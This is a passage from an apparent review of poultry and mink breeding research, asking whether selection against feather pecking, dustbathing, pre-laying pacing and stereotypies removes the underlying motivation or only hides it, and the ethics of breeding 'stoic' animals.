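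The German breeding company Lohmann also selects for blunter beaks. *Innovative Layer Genetics* (2020) estimates the heritability of beak shape at 0.10 to 0.25. According to *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens*, birds with short, blunt beaks tended to have better feathers and lower mortality, but the genetic correlations were weak and varied between lines, from −0.30 to +0.05 for feather quality. Even where this selection works, it may reduce the harm without changing the behaviour, since a hen with a blunt beak can peck as often as before.

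Genomic selection could remove the long wait for deaths. A company reads the DNA of birds from tested families, works out which markers are associated with survival, and then ranks chicks by their own DNA. In Ellen and Bijma's simulation, this cut the time between generations from 99 weeks for cocks and 55 for hens to 33 for both, and let the breeder keep the best 2% of cocks instead of the best 8%. Survival improved faster than under conventional testing, even with a modest accuracy of 0.40. Breeders would still have to record survival or damage in the families that provide the reference data.

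Sensors might eventually identify which hens peck. Ellen, van der Sluis and colleagues (2019), in *Review of Sensor Technologies in Animal Breeding*, examined ways to record the behaviour of individual hens automatically for this purpose. Breeders test families in small groups of sisters, but a farmer's barn may hold thousands of unrelated birds, and a family that is peaceful in a small cage might not be peaceful there. Recording which hens are near each other would also help with this problem. In 2014, Ellen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tried to improve traits that depend on how birds treat each other in large groups. Social effects also don't carry over reliably from one cross to another. Between two commercial crosses, the genetic correlation was almost 1 for a hen's own survival but 0.41 for her effect on others.

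The results on farms are hard to judge. Wageningen University & Research's *Breeding against feather pecking* reports that breeding companies have adopted its models and say they lose fewer birds, but it gives no figures. The Netherlands no longer allows beak trimming, and trials that compare trimmed and untrimmed hens show how large the remaining problem can be. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites death rates of 22% to 37% among untrimmed crossbred hens and 2% to 3% among trimmed hens of the same crosses. In *Effects of Management Strategies on Non-Beak-Trimmed Laying Hens in Furnished Cages*, 8.89% of untrimmed hens died between 18 and 72 weeks of age, compared with 2.55% of trimmed hens.

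The hens and the housing differed between the two trials, so the lower figure in the second can't be taken as progress in breeding. Deaths in the second trial also varied widely, from none in some cages to 26 in others, and enriching the surroundings reduced deaths among the untrimmed hens. The 2025 work on feather scores still describes pecking, feather damage and the resulting deaths as crucial problems for welfare and efficiency. Turkey breeders have only recently begun to include pecking in their programmes.

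## Selection on other behaviours in quail and Leghorn hens

Broodiness almost vanished from Leghorns, but hens from the line selected for low feather pecking still pecked feathers after fifteen generations. Selection experiments on other behaviours can show which outcome is more common. Most used Japanese quail, which start breeding at about two months old, so researchers can raise two or more generations a year.

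The poultry geneticist Paul Siegel expected the second outcome. Jones and Hocking cite his 1993 view, close to Price's, that selective breeding had only changed response thresholds. If he is right, a line bred against a behaviour will show less of it but keep the capacity for it.

### Fear in quail

If a person turns a quail chick on its back, holds it for a few seconds and lets go, the chick often stays motionless, as it might in the grip of a predator. Researchers call this tonic immobility and treat a longer spell as a sign of greater fear. In France in the 1980s, Mills and Faure crossed two commercial strains of quail and timed the chicks' immobility at nine or ten days old. They bred one line from the chicks that stayed still longest and another from those that recovered soonest. By the twentieth generation, according to Jones and Hocking, the first line stayed still 25 times as long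 as the second.

Even a difference that large doesn't mean the short line had lost the response. If long-line birds lay still for five minutes, for example, the short-line average would be 12 seconds. Enriching the birds' surroundings also reduced fearfulness in both lines, so the short line must still have had some fear.

Selection changed more than the reaction to being turned over. Short-line quail were also less likely to freeze, fall silent or back away when a person approached, when they met an unfamiliar object or when they had no shelter. Selection affected their hormones less consistently. When researchers dropped a ball into the home cage, the stress hormone corticosterone rose less in the short line. But mechanical restraint raised it about equally in the two lines, by 7 to 20 times, and in a later test it rose more in the short line. Jones and Hocking suspected that restraint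 was so stressful that it raised corticosterone to its maximum in both lines, and the only explanation they could offer for the later result was genetic drift.

Short-line quail also behaved less fearfully than long-line quail under restraint, so their behaviour was a poor guide to their corticosterone levels. They might be what D'Eath and colleagues call stoics. But corticosterone isn't a direct measure of fear, since it also rises with exertion, and struggling takes more exertion than lying still.

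An American experiment avoided part of the problem by selecting on the hormone itself. Satterlee and Johnson bred quail for a large or small corticosterone response to brief restraint, and the high line's response became at least double the low line's. The low line also had milder hormonal reactions to cold, crating and going without food and water, and its birds behaved less fearfully in many of the same tests. Selection had weakened the hormonal response in a wide range of situations but had not eliminated it.

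### The urge to rejoin companions

Mills and Faure also bred quail for how hard they would run to reach other quail. *Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica) selected for high social motivation rely on conspecifics* describes the five-minute test. A researcher puts a chick six to eight days old in the middle of a corridor, with five other quail in a box at one end. When the chick moves towards them, a treadmill starts and gently pulls it away, so it has to keep running to stay close.

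Each chick's score was the distance it ran to keep up with the others minus the time it spent at the far end. Fear could also affect how a lone chick behaves in a strange corridor, so Mills and Faure adjusted the scores for tonic immobility before choosing parents. The lines differed markedly after one generation, and Jones and Hocking give the scores after 26 generations.

| Line | Average score | Standard deviation |
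|---|---|---|
| High sociability | 1,092 | 675 |
| Unselected control | 134 | 288 |
| Low sociability | −26.9 | 98 |

The high line moved about six times as far from the control average as the low line did. The raw counts of feather pecking were similarly lopsided, probably also because ordinary quail already scored near the bottom of the scale. The low line's average was only about half a control standard deviation below the control line's, so many unselected quail must have been as reluctant to run as a typical low-line bird.

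Tests away from the treadmill are better evidence of what the low line had lost. When researchers suddenly isolated high-line quail, the birds walked, jumped and called for at least 72 hours, and their stress hormones rose temporarily. Isolation had almost no effect on low-line quail. Selection had apparently weakened their distress at being alone as well as their running, so they are unlikely to have been feeling the same distress without showing it.

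Low-line quail still sought company, although being alone hardly disturbed them. They clearly preferred familiar cage mates to strangers when given a choice. On the treadmill they ran to stay with other quail but not with guineafowl or domestic chicks, so they still recognised their own kind.

Mills and Faure's selection of chicks also changed behaviour that develops later in life. As adults, high-line males mated more efficiently than low-line males, with fewer misdirected attempts. *Selection of social traits in juvenile Japanese quail affects adults' behaviour* likewise reports that breeding from sociable or unsociable chicks changed adult behaviour.

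Researchers stopped selecting the lines after generation 45 and have since chosen parents at random within each one. About every three years, they have tested a sample of birds on the treadmill to check that the lines still differ. At generation 78, they were using the lines for experiments on social motivation. Low sociability evidently does a quail little harm in a laboratory, where it doesn't need a flock to warn it of predators.

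### Mating and general activity

A breeder can eliminate a behaviour only if the animals can reproduce without it. Chickens can reproduce without broodiness because incubators can hatch their eggs. Mating is harder to eliminate, because males that never mated would leave no offspring unless someone inseminated the females artificially.

Yang, Dunnington and Siegel (1999), in *Heterosis following long-term bidirectional selection for mating frequency in male Japanese quail*, crossed lines selected for frequent or infrequent mating over 40 generations with each other and with the unselected stock from which both descended. In crosses between the infrequent-mating line and the unselected stock, heterosis (the amount by which crossbred offspring exceed the average of their two parent lines) was 62% when the father came from the infrequent-mating line and 92% when the mother did.

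Those figures imply that one set of unselected chromosomes restores much of the behaviour. If low-line males hardly mated at all, the average of the two parent lines would be half the unselected rate, and the crossbred sons would mate 81% to 96% as often as unselected males. If low-line males mated more often, their crossbred sons' rate would be even closer to the unselected rate or above it. The crosses between Leghorns and broody breeds gave a similar result, since most of the daughters sat. Inbreeding may account for some of the effect in quail, because 40 generations in a small closed line can reduce vigour and crossing restores it.

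Selection changed general activity about equally in both directions. Kjaer (2017), in *Divergent selection on home pen locomotor activity in a chicken model*, started from New Hampshires, an American laying breed. He fitted birds with radio tags at about five weeks old and recorded their movements in the home pen for four or five days. In each generation he mated about ten cocks with twenty hens per line. After six generations the tags registered 7.2 movements an hour in the low line, 14.9 in the control line and 28.7 in the high line.

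Selection had halved activity in one line and doubled it in the other. The control line makes this result more convincing than the early feather-pecking data. The birds were also undisturbed in their usual housing, so fear of a strange test arena can't explain the difference.

### Quail bred for less dustbathing

Dustbathing is a closer comparison with broodiness, because a caged bird can live and breed without it. A quail or hen that dustbathes lies down in loose material, tosses it through her feathers with her wings and feet, rubs against it and shakes it out. This removes stale oil from the feathers. Gerken and Petersen bred some Japanese quail for more dustbathing and others for less.

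The low line also became more fearful. Jones and Hocking's explanation is that the quail had never encountered the bathing material before the test. New things frighten quail, and a frightened bird is unlikely to lie down and bathe. Gerken and Petersen may therefore have bred one line that was wary of new things and another that was not, which would have changed how much the birds dustbathed.

Later work on Mills and Faure's fear lines supports this explanation. *Are there facial indicators of positive emotions in birds* (2018) reports that when both lines could dustbathe, more of the short-immobility quail did so, and they started sooner. Nobody had selected these birds for dustbathing, so selecting on fear alone is enough to change how readily quail dustbathe in a test.

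Jones and Hocking do not say whether any of the low-dustbathing quail stopped bathing altogether. Any that never bathed in the test might still have bathed in dust they had grown up with. It would be fairer to rear both lines on litter and record them in the home pen, as Kjaer did for activity.

It would also have to look for the urge to dustbathe in birds without dust. Quail in bare cages perform the movements of dustbathing on the wire, which researchers call sham dustbathing. *Welfare of ducks, geese and quail on farm*, a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, cites Gerken and Petersen for this behaviour. It also reports that quail bathed a great deal when they were given a bathing substrate again after a period without one, which suggests the motivation had built up. If low-line quail ignored a tray of unfamiliar dust but still sham dustbathed in their cages, selection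 would have left the drive in place. If they did neither, even after weeks without dust, the drive would probably have weakened too.

### Leghorns from four periods in the same cages

In the quail experiments, researchers selected directly on behaviour, whereas egg companies select mostly on production. Comparing old strains of hen with modern ones can show whether selection on production has also changed behaviour. *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles* (Anderson, Jones and colleagues, 2007) compared three old strains with a commercial White Leghorn. Canadian government researchers had founded the old strains from laying stock in 1950, 1959 and 1972 and had let them breed at random since. The paper dates the commercial birds to 1993 in its summary and to 1999 in its methods.

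All the chicks hatched at the same time and grew up in the same conditions. The researchers then observed 48 hens of each strain, six to a cage, from 22 to 90 weeks of age. They also induced a moult by withdrawing feed for up to two weeks. The table gives the acts they recorded per hen in 100 minutes.

| Behaviour | 1950 strain | 1959 strain | 1972 strain | Commercial hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
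| Standing | 27.2 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 28.7 |
| Crouching | 6.9 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Moving | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Preening | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Feeding | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Pecking at inedible objects | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Feather pecking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aggression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference between strains in any of these behaviours, or in drinking, submission or escape. In a fear test scored from 0 to 4, the commercial hens averaged 2.97, within the range of the older strains (2.75 to 3.15). Only feather cover differed, and the differences did not follow the age of the strains. The 1959 and commercial hens had poorer plumage than the other two strains before the moult and better plumage after it.

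The paper concludes from this that long-term selection for production has had no impact on the behaviour patterns of laying hens, but the data can't rule out sizeable differences between strains. The standard error for feeding was 1.7 acts per 100 minutes, so two strains would have had to differ by nearly 5 acts, or about 60% of the usual rate, for the difference to be clear. Commercial hens crouched 30% less than the 1950 strain and moved about a third less, but a study of this size can't show whether those differences are real. It could detect large changes in the same hens over time, such as a three-quarters drop in pecking at inedible objects between the first and second laying cycles.

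The starting date also limits the comparison. Leghorns had stopped sitting long before 1950, so even the oldest strain can't show how they behaved before they lost broodiness, much less how junglefowl behave.

The cages are a further limitation, because hens could not have shown some of the behaviours that matter most to the persistence claim in them. Anderson and colleagues recorded neither dustbathing nor nesting. Each hen had 361 square centimetres of floor and shared her cage with five others. *Space use by 4 strains of laying hens* found that a hen covers 1,000 to 1,200 square centimetres when she dustbathes, which would be about half of the cage. If selection had halved the urge to dustbathe since 1950, this experiment would have missed it, just as observing domestic quail only in cages would miss their ability to incubate.

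### Dustbathing and foraging in hens today

Modern hens dustbathe readily when they can. In an experiment with peat and sand, *Shedding a light on dustbathing preferences* recorded 59 dust baths, of which 44 included the full sequence of movements. White commercial strains, which descend from the Leghorn, bathe for longer than brown ones. Jacobs (2021), in *All chickens do it*, summarises research by Tessa Grebey and colleagues in which two white strains bathed for 13 to 15 minutes at a time and two brown strains for 7 to 9.

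The white strains thus kept a long dust bath although their Leghorn ancestors lost broodiness. Breeders selected against sitting for generations but had no comparable reason to select against dustbathing, so this difference does not show that the drive to dustbathe resists selection better than the drive to sit. A hen that spends a quarter of an hour in the dust still lays her egg, and in a cage without litter, breeders would not see which hens were most inclined to bathe.

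The same applies to much of what hens do. D'Eath and colleagues explain that breeders usually weight a trait by its economic value. According to *Behaviour genetics to help improve chicken welfare*, research has concentrated on behaviours that cause injuries, deaths or lower performance, and there are very few data on behaviours that improve a bird's well-being. Breeders have not selected against some harmful behaviours either. Male quail injure each other, but *A critical review on the welfare of Japanese quail in cage-free housing* reports no attempt to breed males with less motivation to do so. Farmers trim beaks, dim the lights or keep fewer males instead.

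Recent papers nevertheless repeat the persistence claim as a general finding. *Quality of life framework in poultry* states that artificial selection changes how often animals perform behaviours without altering their repertoire. This accurately describes dustbathing and foraging in commercial chickens, but the evidence for it as a general limit on selection comes largely from behaviours that nobody has tried to breed out.

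Selection for other traits can still unintentionally reduce such behaviours. The same paper notes that fast-growing meat chickens dustbathe and explore less, probably because more of their energy goes into growth. A heavy bird may want to bathe but find it tiring, so this is weak evidence that the drive has been lost. Selection for body weight also affected fear. Jones and Hocking report that quail bred only for high body weight had much shorter tonic immobility, a measure of fear, than quail bred for low weight.

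It is not known whether a determined breeder could remove dustbathing. The difference between white and brown strains suggests that some of the variation in how long hens bathe is inherited, so selection could act on it. If dustbathing fell as fast as activity did in Kjaer's low line, by about half every six generations, it would take around 38 generations to reach 1% of its present level, or nearly four decades at one generation a year. The decline in the low feather-pecking line slowed long before reaching such a level, so this estimate may be optimistic.

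Foraging would be harder to breed out, because a hen has to peck to eat. A breeder could select only against the searching and scratching that hens do even when their feeder is full. Leghorns are already less inclined than junglefowl to work for food, though nobody intended this.

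## Selection against pacing in hens and mink, and whether the frustration goes too

Many caged hens pace before they lay. In a pen with litter, a hen about to lay grows restless, moves away from the flock, inspects possible nest sites, then scrapes a hollow in one and sits. Hormones released after ovulation start this sequence about a day later, whether or not she has a nest. According to *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, hens that can't find a suitable site often pace more and sit less, and researchers usually interpret the pacing as frustration. Breeding hens to pace less would relieve that frustration only if they also wanted a nest less.

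### Hens that pace and hens that sit

*Genetic analysis of strain differences in pre-laying behaviour in the fowl* (Mills, 1983) compares two strains from a research flock in Scotland. The S strain came from White Leghorns, and the T strain from a cross between Rhode Island Reds and Light Sussex. Mills kept the hens in individual battery cages and watched each one for the ten minutes before she laid. S hens walked back and forth along the cage wall, and some jumped at the sides or tried to squeeze through the bars. T hens mostly sat. Each hen behaved much the same way before each egg, so Mills needed to score her only once.

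In work published in 1985, Mills and two colleagues bred the S line for more pacing and the T line for more sitting. Pacing in the T line fell only as a side effect, although D'Eath and colleagues describe the work as selection against pacing.

| Generation | S line: paces per minute | S line: time sitting | T line: paces per minute | T line: time sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 27.8 | 18% | 6.6 | 55% |
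| 1 | 30.0 | 7% | 4.2 | 63% |
| 2 | 50.9 | 7% | 3.0 | 71% |

Each of these averages comes from 10 to 28 hens, and only the rise in the S line's pacing was statistically significant. Most T hens had hardly paced to begin with. The median founder took 2.1 paces a minute, but a few heavy pacers raised the average. By the second generation, no T hen showed stereotyped pacing and no S hen sat for long.

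Mills had no unselected control line. He argued that a change in the surroundings was unlikely to explain the results, because the two lines grew up together and moved in opposite directions. But the second generation of both lines reacted more fearfully to being picked up than the founders had, and he suspected the surroundings or differences between batches. Either could also have increased pacing in the S line. The difference between the two strains is therefore better established than their response to selection.

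Crosses between the lines showed that hens inherit pacing and sitting separately. The crossbred daughters of the selected birds took 10 to 11 paces a minute on average, far below 27, the midpoint of the two second-generation lines. They sat for 32% to 45% of the time, close to the midpoint of 39%. When Mills mated crossbred birds back to the S line, some of the daughters paced and others did not. He could not tell whether one gene controlled pacing or many genes acting through a threshold.

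A hen can therefore lack the tendency to pace without having a strong tendency to sit. Some of Mills's hens neither paced nor sat. They typically stood hunched, facing the back of the cage, and occasionally gave the call that hens make before laying. Mills thought that some of these hens might be as frustrated as the pacers but lack the inherited tendency to pace when frustrated.

This is a serious problem for selection against pacing, which would otherwise be easy. Mills estimated that an observer could classify about 80% of the hens in a battery house as pacers or non-pacers in a day. But a breeder who culled the pacers would keep the hunched hens along with the sitting ones. Selecting for sitting, as Mills did in the T line, is less likely to favour hens that are frustrated but stand still.

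### Whether the sitting hens wanted a nest less

In *Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?*, Mason and colleagues (2007) attribute stereotypies (repetitive movements with no apparent function) mainly to frustrated motivation, abnormal brain function, or both. According to D'Eath and colleagues, Mason and colleagues thought that selecting against pacing before laying was more likely to improve welfare than selecting against a stereotypy itself. They took this pacing as a measure of a hen's motivation to find a nest, so breeding hens to pace less would reduce the motivation that caused the problem.

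Appleby and Hughes had already argued in 1991 that nobody had established whether the hens that paced less were any less frustrated without a nest.

One of Mills's experiments partly supports the view that T hens were less frustrated. He took away the hens' food for six hours and then showed them food under a transparent cover. Over ten minutes, second-generation S hens averaged 168 steps and T hens 139, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier experiment by Wood-Gush, hens of both strains paced in front of covered food after 24 hours without eating. T hens can evidently pace when something frustrates them, so the fact that they did not pace before laying suggests that the lack of a nest troubled them less.

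This inference depends on pacing being a good measure of frustration, which is doubtful. In both lines, the hens that paced most before laying were not the ones that took the most steps when they could not reach food. Either a hen can be easily frustrated about food but not about nests, or how much she paces is a poor guide to how frustrated she is.

The T hens still tried to build nests. In the ten minutes before laying, 8 of 16 second-generation T hens made the movements of gathering litter on the bare wire, and 5 of the 16 scraped as if to hollow out a nest. Among S hens, 11 of 20 made each movement, and neither difference was statistically significant. Mills concluded that both strains were strongly motivated to nest and that T hens presumably felt some conflict too, although they did not pace.

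T hens may have wanted a nest as much as S hens did but accepted a poorer one. Mills favoured this explanation, which Wood-Gush had suggested earlier. On this account, some feature of the cage resembled a nest enough for a T hen to start sitting, while an S hen kept looking. In pens with nest boxes, both strains sat and nested, so neither had lost the behaviour.

Mills also tested whether T hens were less choosy in general by offering unfamiliar foods to six hungry hens of each strain. All six S hens started eating whole wheat within three seconds, but five of the six T hens left it alone for 20 minutes. T hens were therefore not more willing to accept substitutes in general, although the test is weak because the T strain was already known to be warier of new things.

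If T hens are only easier to satisfy, Mason and colleagues could be right that such hens are better off but wrong about the reason. The hens would still be motivated to nest, and the cage would partly satisfy that motivation. They could become frustrated again in a cage that lacked whatever feature they had accepted.

### Mink bred for fewer stereotypies

Caged mink also develop stereotypies. *The welfare of farmed mink (Mustela vison) in relation to behavioural selection*, a 2001 review, reports that breeders could reduce fur chewing without apparent harm and could make mink less fearful. It adds that little was known about the effects of selecting against stereotypies. D'Eath and colleagues report that Dutch mink farmers were nevertheless selecting against them by 2002.

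*Stereotypic behaviour in farm mink (Neovison vison) can be reduced by selection* gives the first estimate of how much of the variation in this behaviour is genetic. Hansen, Jeppesen and Berg observed 1,484 adult females and counted a movement as a stereotypy if a mink repeated it at least five times without variation or a specific goal.

Svendsen, Hansen and colleagues (2007) ran the main test of what else changes, in *Selection against stereotypic behaviour may have contradictory consequences*. They compared 139 mink from a line bred for many stereotypies with 132 from a line bred for few. They measured cortisol breakdown products in the animals' droppings and recorded temperament, growth and reproduction. The low line performed fewer stereotypies and had lower baseline cortisol, but its mink were more afraid of people.

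The hormone result suggests that low-line mink were less stressed when nobody disturbed them. But their fear of people would add stress whenever someone came to feed or handle them. Which effect matters more is hard to judge without knowing how long the fear lasts after each visit.

Some mink might also have been selected for the low-stereotypy line because they were fearful. If an observer stands near the cages to count stereotypies, a frightened mink may hide in its nest box and get a low score. Fear can't easily explain the whole result, because hiding from observers would not by itself lower a mink's baseline cortisol.

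Droppings are useful for measuring cortisol in animals that fear people. In *Stress and stereotypic behaviour in mink (Mustela vison)*, Malmkvist, Jeppesen and Palme found that mink excrete 83% of their cortisol in their droppings, and that excretion peaks about four hours after the cortisol circulates in the blood. A fresh dropping therefore mostly reflects the animal's state before the researcher arrived. In their sample of 162 females, mink with many stereotypies had baseline cortisol about 54% higher than mink with few. Exertion could account for some of that difference, as with corticosterone in quail.

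Studies of how mink respond to sudden stress are less consistent. D'Eath and colleagues cite a review by Mason and Latham in which mink with many stereotypies often had smaller hormonal responses than other mink, which may mean that the movements helped them to cope. But Hansen and Jeppesen reported in 2006 that mink with many stereotypies had larger cortisol responses to handling. If stereotypies help mink to cope, breeding out the behaviour could leave them with the same frustration and no way to relieve it.

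A mink can stop performing stereotypies without any change in its genes. In *Running in a running wheel substitutes for stereotypies in mink*, Hansen and Damgaard (2009) gave wheels to 30 of 62 females bred for high or low stereotypy and restricted feed for all 62 over the winter. None of the mink with a wheel performed stereotypies, even those from the high line. Anyone who counted only stereotypies could have mistaken these high-line females for low-line ones, although they were running in the wheels instead. So even if low-line mink perform no stereotypies, they may still have an urge to run.

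Breeders could select against fear at the same time. A 1999 European recommendation, which D'Eath and colleagues quote, already advises fur farmers not to breed from strongly fearful animals. Following it would exclude the shyest of the mink with few stereotypies, but it would also leave fewer animals to choose from, so stereotypies would decline more slowly.

### Telling a lost want from a hidden one

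The frustrated hens that stand still in Mills's account would be "stoics", animals that suffer without showing it. D'Eath and colleagues compare such animals with sheep that grow well despite parasites. A farmer who only weighs the flock can't tell these sheep from ones that were never infected. A breeder who selects for better walking in lame animals might likewise get animals that walk normally on painful feet.

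Selecting against a sign of poor welfare can make the sign less reliable. A hen that does not pace may well be content if she comes from an unselected flock, but one whose flock has been selected against pacing for generations may descend from hens that stood still when frustrated. Researchers therefore need to check selected animals with a measure that breeders have not selected on, and most of the obvious ones are missing for these hens and mink.

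| Evidence | S and T hens | High- and low-stereotypy mink |
|---|---|---|
| Stress hormones | None known | Lower baseline in the low line |
| Heart rate | A study from 1985 | None known |
| Work for access | None known | None known |
| Rebound after deprivation | None known | None known |
| Other behaviour | Nest-building movements in both lines | More fear of people in the low line |

Corticosterone levels in hens need careful interpretation because they rise before laying and fall soon afterwards. A high level in a sitting T hen might come from laying itself rather than frustration. A researcher could avoid this by measuring each hen on some days with a nest box and on others without. If taking the box away raised corticosterone as much in T hens as in S hens, the T hens would probably be frustrated without showing it.

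The heart-rate study, by Mills, Duncan and two colleagues, was a companion to the work on pacing. Walking raises the heart rate even in a contented hen, so comparing pacing hens with sitting ones can't settle whether the frustration goes too. It would be more informative if a T hen's heart beat faster when she sat without a nest box than when she sat with one. Heart rate can reveal a reaction that doesn't show in behaviour. Some wild penguins, for example, barely change their behaviour when people approach, yet their heart rate stays high for a long time. *Telemetric measurement of heartbeat sound during behavioural testing in laying hens* (2000) reports that the high and low feather-pecking lines also differed in heart rate during tests in which their behaviour did not differ significantly.

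The most direct test would be to make hens work for a nest, for instance by pushing the weighted door once used with broody hens. If a T hen pushed as hard as an S hen to reach a nest box, she would still want something better than her cage floor. If she pushed only lightly, she might have lost the motivation to nest, or the cage might already satisfy it. The experimenter could distinguish these by repeating the test in a cage where sitting was uncomfortable. A hen that then began to push hard, or to pace, would still have the motivation to nest.

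Breeders could spoil this test too by selecting on it. Kanis and colleagues suggested in 2004 that breeders might use learned tasks to choose pigs that were less motivated to change their surroundings. D'Eath and colleagues warn that this could favour pigs that are apathetic, bad at learning the task, or unwilling to act to escape stress.

A rebound after deprivation, like that of quail given dust again, is a less useful sign of the urge to nest, because each ovulation triggers that urge anew and it need not build up from one egg to the next. A hen could badly want a nest every day and still show no rebound when she got one. For mink, an experimenter could remove the wheels for several weeks, return them and count the turns. If the low-line mink ran much more than before, they would still have an urge to run that they did not express as stereotypies.

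### If the want really has gone

The opposite worry is that breeding might produce animals that react to very little, which D'Eath and colleagues call "zombies". Neither line discussed here fits that description. When T hens could not reach food, they preened, made nest-building movements and took almost as many steps as S hens. The low-stereotypy mink were more fearful of people. D'Eath and colleagues think breeders could avoid producing zombies by recording many kinds of behaviour and checking which change together.

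They are less troubled by zombies than by stoics because they think an animal's feelings matter most. They think an animal with few desires is no worse off than one with many, as long as it can satisfy the ones it has. For example, they ask whether a pet dog with no desire to hunt isn't better off than a wolf-like dog that people prevent from hunting.

Others object that reshaping an animal to suit its housing violates its integrity, even if the animal feels no worse. The 1995 Banner report, by a British government committee, called the deliberate breeding of animals with a reduced capacity for higher mental states "objectionable in its own right". But farmers have always bred animals to suit human purposes, so objectors have to explain which changes go too far. One answer is that integrity comes in degrees, and that changing a cow's behaviour is more serious than changing her resistance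 to disease.

A different objection draws on John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1863 that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Mill argued that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Applied to farm animals, this means a life with more wants can be better than one with fewer, even if some of those wants go unmet. But Mill relied on the judgement of people who had known both kinds of life, and no hen has lived both with and without the urge to nest.

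The argument from richness also depends on whether the animal can act on her wants. An S hen in a bare cage gains nothing from wanting a nest if she paces before every egg and never finds one. In a barn with nest boxes, she may enjoy acting on that want, since hens seem to find nest building rewarding in itself. So even someone who cares only about feelings could object to removing the urge to nest from hens that will live in barns.

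Mills proposed finding out what hens need, designing housing to meet those needs as far as cost allowed, and only then selecting against the problems that remained. He argued that if deep-litter pens became standard, pacing before laying would no longer be a problem and breeders would not need to select against it. Hens bred for cages might do worse in such pens. S hens seemed choosier about where they nested, and people who kept both strains thought S hens laid fewer eggs on the floor. A hen that accepts a wire cage as a nest may also accept a patch of litter, where her eggs are more likely to get dirty or broken.
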